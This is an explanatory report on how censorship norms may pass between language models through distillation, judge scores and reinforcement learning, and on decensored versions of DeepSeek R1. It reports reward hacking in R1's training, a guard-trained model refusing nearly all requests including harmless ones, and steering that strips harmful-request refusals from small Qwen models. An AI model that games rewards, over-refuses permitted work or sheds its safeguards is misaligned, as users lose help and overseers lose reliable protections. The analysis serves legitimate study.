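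The student improved at financial reasoning, but GPT-OSS reached the same score when it learned from its own corrected answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the student learned anything specific to DeepSeek. A stronger test of whether censorship is transferred along with the skill would be a longer run in which DeepSeek taught the student something it couldn't have learned from its own answers.

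Results from one pair of models can't be assumed to hold for others. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, swapping the teacher and student sometimes changed the strength of transfer considerably. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them when it was the student.

Some press coverage reported the reverse of what CTGT found. The Swedish news report *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship is leaking into American AI", Realtid, 2026) presents the study as evidence that a student model can inherit Beijing's censorship, apparently because Realtid mistook the researchers' hypothesis for their result. Further down, the report says that the censorship didn't always transfer fully, which still implies that some of it did. Semafor, which reported the study first, described the result correctly.

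### The case nobody has tested

The most important missing experiment would have a censoring Chinese model teach a student from the same model family, using data without political content. The theorem applies most directly to such pairs, and Konig and colleagues found substantial transfer of a different refusal habit in Qwen. CTGT said it planned to try a Chinese teacher with a student such as Qwen next, but no one appears to have published such a test as of early October 2026.

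If CTGT keeps DeepSeek as the teacher and uses Qwen as the student, the two models will share a country of origin but not their starting weights. Qwen may also censor before training, so the researchers would have to measure the change in its behaviour. A better test would take two versions of one Qwen model, one that censors and one that doesn't, and have both answer the same mathematics questions. The researchers would then train one copy of the uncensored version on each set of answers and compare the two copies on LineageEval's political pairs.

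The result would matter to a developer who removes the censorship from R1 and then trains the modified model on the original R1's mathematical answers to restore any lost skill. Both models come from the same pre-trained weights, and a filter would find nothing about China in the answers. If subliminal learning can pass on state norms as it does a preference for owls, this training could also restore some of the censorship.

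## What happens when the censoring model is the judge?

A developer can exclude all of R1's writing from a student's training data and still use R1, or another censoring model, to select which answers the student learns from. Suppose a student gives a candid answer about Taiwan's independence movement 90% of the time and an evasive one 10% of the time. The judge can change those percentages through its selections, even though it can't write new answers for the student.

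### Filtering and ranking answers

The simplest job for a judge is to filter training examples. The developer collects many answers, has the judge score them, discards the low scorers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are candid and 10 are evasive. If the judge rejects half of the candid answers and none of the evasive ones, 45 candid and 10 evasive answers remain, and the evasive share rises from 10% to 18%. An auditor who reads those 55 answers will find mostly candid history, and can see the bias only by examining the answers the developer discarded.

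A guard model that filters questions rather than answers removes the Taiwan question altogether, so the student gets no new training on the subject and probably keeps answering as it did before.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the one it prefers. Many developers train on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the student more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one, relative to the starting model. If the judge rejects a candid answer, DPO therefore makes the student less likely to write it, whereas a filter would only remove it from the training data.

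Developers can build such pairs without a judge. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on pairs in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made the model worse on every evaluation, while training on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code, so the model was learning from the difference between the two Qwen models.

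This makes the political effect hard to guess. If both Qwen models give the same official statement about Taiwan, the student learns little about Taiwan from the pair. But if the smaller model gives a rambling answer that includes some actual history, while the larger one gives the official statement, the student learns to repeat the statement. A developer could check for this by reading the chosen and rejected answers in the political pairs side by side, but reading only the chosen answers wouldn't be enough.

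### What a score does in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward. Developers usually combine it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the student doesn't forget how to write while it chases points. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the student $\pi$ that maximises

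$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the student's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best student, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

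Suppose the judge scores the evasive answer about Taiwan 1 point higher than the candid one. With $\beta = 1$, the evasive answer's weight grows from 0.10 to $0.10 \times 2.72 = 0.27$ while the candid answer's stays at 0.90, so the probability of evasion rises from 10% to about 23%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55, and the probability rises to about 86%. The same judge has a different effect in each case, so a developer can't tell how much damage a biased judge will do without knowing the training settings.

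Repeating the training has the same effect as a weaker penalty. If the developer takes the student with 23% evasion as the new starting model and trains again with $\beta = 1$, evasion rises to 45%, then to 69% and 86% in the next two rounds.

The student model learns only from differences between the judge's scores. If the judge takes five points off every answer about Taiwan, candid or not, the deduction doesn't change the student's answers.

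DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In R1's training, each group had 16 answers. If 14 are candid and 2 evasive, and the judge gives each kind a fixed score that is higher for the evasive ones, the evasive answers end up at +2.65 and the candid ones at −0.38. These results are the same whether the judge's scores differ by a whole point or a hundredth of one. In practice, scores also vary with accuracy and style, which would partly mask a tiny gap. But a judge that marks frank answers down slightly and consistently could matter more under GRPO than the size of its bias suggests.

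Sampling also limits what a judge can reward. An answer that the student writes 10% of the time will appear in about 81% of groups of 16 samples. One that it writes 0.1% of the time will appear in fewer than 2%, so the judge can rarely reward it. An American model that almost never recites Beijing's position is therefore less likely to learn to do so from a judge than from a teacher.

### Questions that the judge never scores

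The formula applies to each question separately. If a developer uses a censoring judge only to grade proofs, the training objective contains no term for the question about Taiwan, even if the judge would score one of the two answers much higher than the other.

The protection isn't complete, because a model uses the same weights for every question. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, training on Taiwan alone raised censorship on other sensitive subjects, and the effect of a judge's scores on questions about Chinese companies, for example, could spread in the same way. Scores on pure mathematics seem much less likely to have this effect, because subliminal learning depends on the detail in a teacher's output, and a single score for a proof contains very little.

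For a developer with a narrow task, choosing training questions that avoid politics is a reasonable first defence. This works less well for a general assistant, because its training questions come from real users and some will be about politics.

### When the teacher grades every token

In ordinary distillation the teacher writes and the student imitates. In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher grades every token, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) puts it. The grade for token $y_t$ compares the probabilities that the teacher $\pi_T$ and the student $\pi_\theta$ give it:

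$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the student starts its answer about Taiwan with a word to which it gives a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 1%. The grade is −3.9. If the student instead starts with the first word of the official statement, to which it gives 10% and the teacher gives 90%, the grade is +2.2. Training uses these grades as rewards, so the teacher acts as a judge that grades each word, whereas an ordinary reward is one number for the whole answer.

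On-policy distillation can also shift a student much further than an ordinary judge can. It is equivalent to the reward formula with $\beta = 1$ and a score of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_0)$ for the whole answer. The starting probability then cancels out, so the optimal student is an exact copy of the teacher. If the teacher evades the Taiwan question 95% of the time, training moves the student towards 95% too, however rarely it evaded the question at the start. With the judge that had a one-point preference, the student's evasion rate stopped at 23%.

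DeepSeek used this method to build V4. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company explains that it replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier models. It first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO. More than ten of these specialists then graded a single student, which became the released model. The training minimises

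$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight.

DeepSeek found that grading only the tokens the student wrote was too noisy, so at each position it compared the student's and the specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. This makes the judge more like a teacher, because a specialist that gives the first word of a stock phrase a high probability can directly raise the student's probability for that word, even if the student never writes the phrase.

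How the student answers political questions depends on which specialist grades them. DeepSeek intends the student to learn mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the coding specialist, but a question about Taiwan falls under neither. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the choices in any such merger: which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets and what happens when teachers conflict. If a specialist in general conversation recites the official position, these choices determine how much of it reaches the final model. Yu and colleagues found that V4 Flash censors heavily, but it could have learned to do so at another stage of training.

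All the teachers in this case belong to DeepSeek, so the merger moves norms within one company. The method is common. Hugging Face's article describes versions of it at Xiaomi, Z.ai and NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialists. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

The article also describes a repair technique from the American company Thinking Machines. After fine-tuning a model on new material, the developer has the earlier version grade it, which restores behaviour that the fine-tuning erased. Using this technique on a decensored model could undo the decensoring. If the original censoring model also graded answers to political questions, it would reward the official statements.

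### DeepSeek's own judges

DeepSeek has used its models as judges since at least V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having V3 judge answers to open-ended questions and using the results as feedback for V3 itself. DeepSeek calls this a constitutional AI approach, after Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. It adds that further "constitutional inputs" can steer the model in whatever direction they set. A sentence about national unity would work as well as one about politeness, although there is no evidence that DeepSeek used an input about national unity.

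V3 does well on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers. It averaged 87.0, close to the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reached 89.6 when the majority of six votes was used. But the test covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, so a high score is weak evidence of how V3 would rank two accounts of the June 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

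Voting reduces random errors but strengthens a consistent bias. If a judge picks the official answer 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes will pick it about 84% of the time.

V3 then helped to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two reward models for general questions, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order. It kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1 point, which left 66,000. That cut-off would have removed pairs in which V3 slightly preferred the official answer, but kept those in which the preference was strong.

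The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers that DeepSeek had labelled safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines". That phrase doesn't show whether any of the labelled answers were about Taiwan.

If the safety set included political questions, two details of the design would favour evasion. First, each question belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its answer earned only that set's reward. A stock statement that didn't answer a political question in the safety set could therefore get full marks, because nothing took points off for being unhelpful. Second, the safety model scored the reasoning trace along with the answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the answer. A trace that recalled the killings in Tiananmen Square before giving a stock reply might lose points for doing so, which would make an empty trace the safest.

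This could explain why R1 skips its reasoning on the subjects it censors, but it is only a conjecture. Fine-tuning on official statements paired with empty reasoning traces would have had the same effect, as it did in the Taiwan experiment.

The safety model seems a more likely source of R1's norms than V3's judgements. V3 censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 censors, so its preferences alone are unlikely to have produced a model so much stricter. The reward models also had limited time to influence R1, because DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without giving better answers. But the penalty for diverging from the starting model was tiny ($\beta = 0.001$), so it would hardly have limited the rewards' effect during those 400 steps.

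With V4, DeepSeek dropped separate reward models of this kind. For tasks that no simple rule can check, the model being trained also grades the answers using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its grading. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small amount of human annotation. The drawback for political subjects is that writing and grading use the same weights. If the model has learned to treat the official position on Taiwan as the correct answer, it may grade by that standard too, with fewer human judgements to contradict it.

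### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard, a family of judge models that anyone can use to label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe in 119 languages and dialects. The models come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of their categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics".

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, defines the category more narrowly than its name suggests. It covers deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that is "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or cause social harm. An accurate account of 1989 shouldn't fall under it.

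Whether the guard follows that definition depends on its training labels. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the examples that had none, and the team checked this method against a small set that people had labelled. So the guard learned largely what other Qwen models label unsafe. Those models censor some subjects themselves, and voting is unlikely to correct a bias they share.

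The team also tested the guard on PolST, an in-house Chinese set about politically sensitive topics. The table compares the results for prompts with those on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest, a general safety test. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. "Controversial" counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

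| Guard model | F1, general safety prompts | F1, PolST prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 70.3 | 19.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.0 | 17.8 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 60.7 | 5.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 84.8 | 72.3 |

WildGuard performs well in Chinese on the general test, so language can't explain its 17.8 on PolST. A score that low means it flagged only about a tenth of the prompts that the Qwen Team counts as harmful. The guards evidently classify different political prompts as harmful. PolyGuard-Qwen, which is built on a Qwen model, scores highest among the other developers' guards.

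These numbers don't prove that Qwen3Guard enforces state norms. A guard without a category for political falsehoods would miss the PolST prompts even if every one were a plain lie. Without seeing the prompts, an outsider can't tell whether they are lies or criticism.

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) ran several guards on 665 prompts from Taiwanese users, about a fifth of them unsafe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked a model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it might mean for the Taiwan Strait. That request doesn't ask for anything demonstrably false, although a cautious reader might object to inventing a statement for a real president.

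The researchers work for the Taiwanese telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom and were presenting a competing guard. Eighteen prompts is also a small number. Models from outside China overblock too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0% of the safe prompts, against 3.9% for Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard's false alarms were overwhelmingly political, while the errors that Chu and colleagues examined in Meta's Llama Guard were mostly missed slang and implied hate. Loose mode cut Qwen3Guard's false alarms by about two-thirds, so the guard probably rated many of these prompts controversial rather than unsafe. The choice of mode therefore matters when a developer uses the guard as a judge.

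### The guard as a reward

The Qwen Team used the guard to train another model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. In one version, the reward was 1 if the guard rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when it rated either one "controversial".

A second version added a separate model's score for helpfulness. It capped the reward at −10 for unsafe answers and at −5 for refusals. These are the results without reasoning traces, as judged by WildGuard, a guard from another developer:

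| Model | Safe answers | Refusals | Score on AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 12.9% | 19.1 |
| Trained on the guard's verdict alone | 100% | 96.6% | 19.5 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 98.1% | 5.3% | 18.2 |

With the guard alone, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the refusal rate covers them all, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. As in the Taiwan experiment, its mathematics score barely reflected the change.

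This is direct evidence that a guard's verdicts can greatly change a student's behaviour. It isn't evidence about political norms, because the training used general harmful requests and the team didn't report how the student answered political questions.

On political subjects, however, the combined reward could favour template and slanted answers over candid answers and refusals, much as China's paired tests for refusing too little and refusing too much do. Suppose the guard flagged a candid answer about Taiwan as unsafe. That answer could get at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while a fluent statement of the official position would avoid both caps and keep its full score for helpfulness. Whether this happens depends on how the guard rates candid answers, which a developer can check in an afternoon by running it on a few dozen of them.

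### How DeepSeek scores political text

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how models judge text on contested subjects. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 statements on each of 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. In one condition the researchers didn't identify the author, and in the others they attributed the statement, often falsely, to a source such as another model or "a person from China".

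When no author was named, the models mostly agreed with one another, and their average ratings were above 90%. DeepSeek therefore judged most subjects much as the other models did. Taiwan's sovereignty was the clearest exception. On that subject, DeepSeek's average rating was 91.7% for its own statements, 86.6% for Mistral's, 82.9% for o3-mini's and only 56.3% for Grok's. At least some of Grok's statements supported Taiwan's independence.

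A judge in training normally sees answers without an author, so this condition is the most relevant. If a developer divided these ratings by ten and used them as rewards with $\beta = 1$, the gap between DeepSeek's statements and Grok's would raise the probability of an answer like DeepSeek's from 10% to about 79%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the researchers asked the judge to rate its agreement, and a judge that disagrees with an essay may still grade it fairly when told to assess quality.

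All four models gave a statement lower agreement ratings when it was attributed to a person from China, although a judge with a pro-Chinese bias might be expected to favour Chinese authors. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by 6.18% over all topics and by 24.43% on politics and international relations. On those political topics, Grok's ratings fell by 14.22% and o3-mini's by 2.64%.

Two examples suggest that DeepSeek applied the official position as a rule about what Chinese speakers may say, rather than as a reason to favour those speakers. It rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Its rating for such statements also fell from 50% to 0% when the researchers told it that it had written them.

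That explanation doesn't fit all the results. DeepSeek's ratings of statements about the war in Ukraine also fell by 23.19% when the author was Chinese, while its ratings of statements about Gaza rose slightly. The two explanations about Taiwan are single cases, and a model's account of its rating may not describe the real cause.

Still, the results matter for auditing judges, because a test with anonymous answers could find a moderate bias on Taiwan and miss a much larger one that appears when the prompt mentions a Chinese author. A judge might react the same way to a student whose instructions describe it as a Chinese company's assistant. Germani and Spitale tested only statements and ratings, so whether this happens in training is unknown.

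### The missing experiment

A direct test would train a student on a censoring judge's scores and compare its political answers before and after training. None of the studies above does this, though they provide evidence about separate steps. DeepSeek's ratings sometimes depend on the official position, Qwen3Guard's false alarms are mostly political, and a guard's verdicts can change a student drastically. These findings aren't enough to infer the size of the combined effect, because it depends on the questions, the student's initial behavior and the strength of the penalty.

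The experiment needs two judges that differ only in the norm, such as R1 and a decensored copy of it. Both would first score the same pairs of candid and official answers. Given the difference in their scores, the formula predicts how much each judge should change the student.

The student should be a non-Chinese model with little censorship of its own. GPT-OSS-120B would suit, since its political gap on LineageEval was close to zero. But if it never evades a question about Taiwan, neither judge will have an evasive answer to reward. The researchers would therefore also need a copy lightly fine-tuned to evade about 10% of the time.

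Each judge would train one set of students on political questions and another on mathematics alone. A further control would shuffle the scores among the answers to each question, to separate the judge's influence from the side effects of training. The same answers and scores could also be used for filtering and for DPO, to show which method passes on the most censorship.

People, or models unrelated to either judge, should then rate the students' answers and count refusals, template answers and slanted answers separately. If only the students trained on political questions changed, a developer could safely let a censoring model grade proofs and code. If the students trained on mathematics changed too, keeping politics out of the questions wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to replace the judge.

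## Can further training remove the norms?

The experiment with two judges needs a copy of R1 that no longer censors. Three companies say they have decensored R1, meaning they changed it to answer questions DeepSeek trained it to avoid. Perplexity, an American AI search company, was the first. It released R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*.

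### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity's complaint about R1 was partly commercial. eWeek describes a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 made no prediction and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, including the risk that China might retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

To turn R1 into R1 1776, Perplexity's experts first listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The company used the list to build a multilingual classifier for those subjects, then ran it over prompts from its own users. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying that it included only prompts from users who had explicitly given permission. The classifier flagged about 40,000 prompts as sensitive with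 high confidence, and Perplexity dropped any that contained personal information. It then paired each remaining prompt with a factual answer and a reasoning trace in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of making R1 1776, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out that the company hasn't disclosed where it got them. The answers could come from people, another company's model or R1 itself, so outsiders can't identify R1 1776's teacher.

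Each training example replaced an official statement with a factual answer and showed R1 a full reasoning trace on a subject where it normally leaves the trace empty. The added reasoning may have mattered as much as the factual answer, because the original R1 usually answers these questions once it starts to reason.

The classifier's high threshold probably selected mostly obvious cases, such as questions about Tiananmen or Xinjiang. It might have missed questions about Australia's foreign policy, on which CEIAS later found Chinese models adopting Beijing's positions. Perplexity's training could therefore have corrected the model's answers to the obvious questions without changing its answers to the less obvious ones.

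### Perplexity's own tests

Perplexity claims in its model card for *R1 1776* that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but the test it describes is narrower. Perplexity gave the model over 1,000 examples in several languages, and people and language models judged how likely it was to evade the question or give an overly sanitised answer. A fluent answer could therefore pass even if it was full of mistakes.

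R1 1776 censored nothing on that test, while the original R1 censored about 85% of the prompts, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5%, o3-mini about 1% and GPT-4o none.

Perplexity's figure for DeepSeek-V3 was roughly 73%, far above the 13% that Naseh and colleagues found. Perplexity's graders also counted evasive answers, and its prompts were in several languages. Either could explain the difference. If Perplexity's figure is more accurate, V3 already censored heavily, and R1's post-training added much less censorship than the 13% figure implies.

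Perplexity also reported, from its own tests, that the training left R1's other abilities intact. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original scored 80.96%, a difference of less than one problem. On MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading comprehension) and MATH-500, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point.

### An independent test

Naseh and colleagues independently tested the main claim by sending R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. R1 1776 gave no refusals or template answers, so Perplexity's training completely removed the open forms of censorship for prompts in English.

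The researchers also compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with that of the answers the original R1 gave after they induced it to reason. They used 600 of the prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58.17% of the pairs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. If both answers were equally likely to be chosen, a split as uneven as GPT-4.1's would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

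One prompt asked how the work of the dissident Qin Yongmin related to wider political developments in China. R1 1776 called him a former student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false because Qin had signed the charter but not helped write it, and his activism went back to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s. The original R1 described his career correctly, including his role in founding the China Democracy Party.

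Both false claims make Qin resemble better-known dissidents. If many of the 40,000 training answers discussed Tiananmen and Charter 08, R1 1776 may have learned to bring them up whenever it was asked about a critic of the Party, much as R1 had learned to bring up national unity. Perplexity's answers may also have contained details that R1 had never learned, and training on them could have taught it to make confident claims about facts it hadn't learned. Both explanations are guesses from a single example.

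The accuracy result also has weaknesses. Both judges are OpenAI models, which can be wrong about obscure dissidents too. The two models' shares add up to 100%, so the judges apparently had to pick a winner even when both answers were right, and the percentages don't show how many false statements either model made. The researchers were also comparing R1 1776 with their own technique. Still, both judges favored the same model overall, and the finding is stronger evidence against Perplexity's claim of accuracy than anything in Perplexity's own tests is for it.

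Naseh and colleagues also tried to measure bias, using an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, that they treated as relatively unbiased about China. GPT-4.1 judged whether the original R1 or R1 1776 gave the answer closer to o3-mini-high's, and chose the original R1 69.83% of the time. They suggest that R1 1776 may therefore still be biased, or may have moved away from neutral answers. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because two answers can be similar in length or structure and still differ politically, and an OpenAI model isn't a neutral standard.

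### Languages other than English

R1 censored nearly all the same prompts in Chinese, so a developer with Chinese-speaking users needs to know whether Perplexity's training also worked in Chinese. Fine-tuning in one language usually affects others, but the effect is often strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Perplexity describes its 40,000 prompts as multilingual but doesn't give each language's share.

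The best evidence comes from Microsoft, which tested R1 1776 as a rival to its own decensored model. In the company blog post introducing that model, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues report giving R1 1776 about 3,300 prompts on blocked subjects in 11 languages. It answered 99.1% and failed on about 30. If Chinese was one of the 11 languages and had an equal share, about 300 prompts were in Chinese. R1 1776 would then have answered about 90% of the Chinese prompts even if all its failures were among them.

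That rules out a general return of refusals in Chinese, at least on Microsoft's prompts, but the refusal rate could still be noticeably higher in Chinese than in English, and an average over 11 languages would hide the difference. The result also reveals little about slant. A model that refuses in neither language might still describe 1989 more frankly in English, because more of its English pre-training text was frank.

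Microsoft reports in its model card for *MAI-DS-R1* that, after this training, R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on the Chinese version of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. Perplexity had found no such loss, but the four public tests it used are in English. R1 1776 could have lost ability, or the automatic scorer may have failed to recognise a change in how it presents its answers in Chinese. Either way, a developer who trains a model to speak freely about Chinese politics should repeat the ordinary tests in Chinese as well.

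### Microsoft's version

Microsoft released its own decensored R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. It trained the model with about 350,000 examples on blocked subjects, nearly nine times as many as Perplexity used. Hassan and colleagues started from keywords, turned each into several questions, translated these into various languages, and had R1 and some of Microsoft's internal models write the reasoning and answers. The model's Azure page, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, mentions only R1 as their source.

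R1 therefore helped write the data that removed its own censorship. This is less surprising given how readily R1 answers once it reasons, but Hassan and colleagues don't explain how they got candid answers from it. One advantage over Perplexity's approach is that the answers R1 wrote couldn't pick up the political slant of another company's model. But they could keep R1's own slant, for example by leaving the camps out of an account of Xinjiang.

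MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of the 3,300 prompts, about seven more than R1 1776. The much larger dataset made almost no difference on this measure.

Microsoft reports a bigger difference in what it calls satisfaction. An internal language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for relevance to the question, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as the original R1 and 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 scored lower because its answers were "templated", factual but not always to the point. If they are right, Perplexity replaced one set of stock answers with a more informative set, which would fit the errors about Qin Yongmin. But a relevance score doesn't measure accuracy, and Microsoft designed the test, chose the judge and built the highest-scoring model.

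Hassan and colleagues say that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many prompts as the original R1. Since MAI-DS-R1 answered 99%, R1 must have answered about 45% of a set that Microsoft describes as blocked. R1 may have blocked some prompts on one occasion and answered them on another. Or Microsoft may have counted some template answers as responses, in which case the 99% figure may overstate how often MAI-DS-R1 gave a real answer.

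Giving R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 the same 600 prompts that Naseh and colleagues used would help explain the loss of accuracy. If MAI-DS-R1 matched the original R1, Perplexity's replacement answers would be the likely cause. If it also did worse, the cause might be retraining on these subjects at all.

### Compressed R1 and the models of 2026

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses models to make them cheaper to run, announced a third version in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025). The company removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion weights, and says it also located and removed the weights that stored political restrictions. It then used a "healing process", which in compression usually means further training, to restore the model's accuracy.

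The healing, or training after the deletion, makes it hard to tell whether deleting particular weights removed the censorship. If the healing data included frank answers about China, that training could have removed the censorship, as it did for Perplexity, and the deletion might have contributed little. A copy given the same healing without the deletion would show how much the training did on its own.

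There is also little evidence that the censorship is gone. Multiverse Computing refers to "extensive tests", but its announcement gives no number of questions or rate of censorship, only one example answer from before and one from after. Small tests can't reliably show that a model never censors. If a model still censored one sensitive question in ten, someone who tried ten such questions would see no censorship about 35% of the time. Multiverse did run six standard benchmarks and reports minimal losses, but these cover general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, and have little to do with censored topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

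In July 2026 the company released decensored versions of two newer models, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports that both now answer at rates comparable to Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1, which the company regards as uncensored by default. Those models also refuse some requests, so matching them is a more sensible target than answering everything. The company measured this on an internal benchmark that mixes Chinese political questions with other sensitive prompts and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's protections).

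The scores for ordinary abilities moved in both directions:

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Decensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GLM 5.1 | 25.60 | 30.16 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | GLM 5.1 | 42.00 | 38.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Qwen 3.6 27B | 82.01 | 79.47 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.53 | 55.07 |
| τ²-bench (customer-service tasks) | Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.57 | 94.44 |

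These include the largest changes Multiverse Computing reports, and none is dramatic. Decensoring evidently needn't ruin a model for everyday work. But the company published no test of whether the new political answers are true, and R1 1776 did badly on the truth of its political answers.

### Protection against harmful requests

A model learns to refuse questions about Tiananmen and requests for help building a bomb during the same post-training, and it often refuses both in the same words. Removing one kind of refusal could therefore weaken the other.

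García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), three researchers at Multiverse, measured this side effect in *Refusal Steering*. They shifted the models' activations while the models ran, as Cyberey and Evans had done, rather than retraining them, so their numbers may not carry over to fine-tuning. They tested three Qwen models on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and on 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse. A judge model counted evasive and state-aligned answers as refusals too.

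| Qwen model | Political refusals, before | Political refusals, after | Harmful refusals, before | Harmful refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

The largest model lost most of its political refusals but kept its protection against harmful requests. The 4B model without reasoning kept the least protection and ended up complying with nearly half of the harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that a large model represents the two kinds of refusal separately, while a small one combines them. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the comparison includes only one large model and two small ones, which also differ in architecture.

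The 99% is also the best result from eight versions of the method that the researchers tried on the 80B model. With the other seven, the model's refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92%. The version that reached 99% lowered the model's score on engineering questions from 76.88% to 67.70%. It may also have removed too many political refusals. The researchers had considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable for the political set, because some of its prompts incite insurrection, and the 80B model ended up below that.

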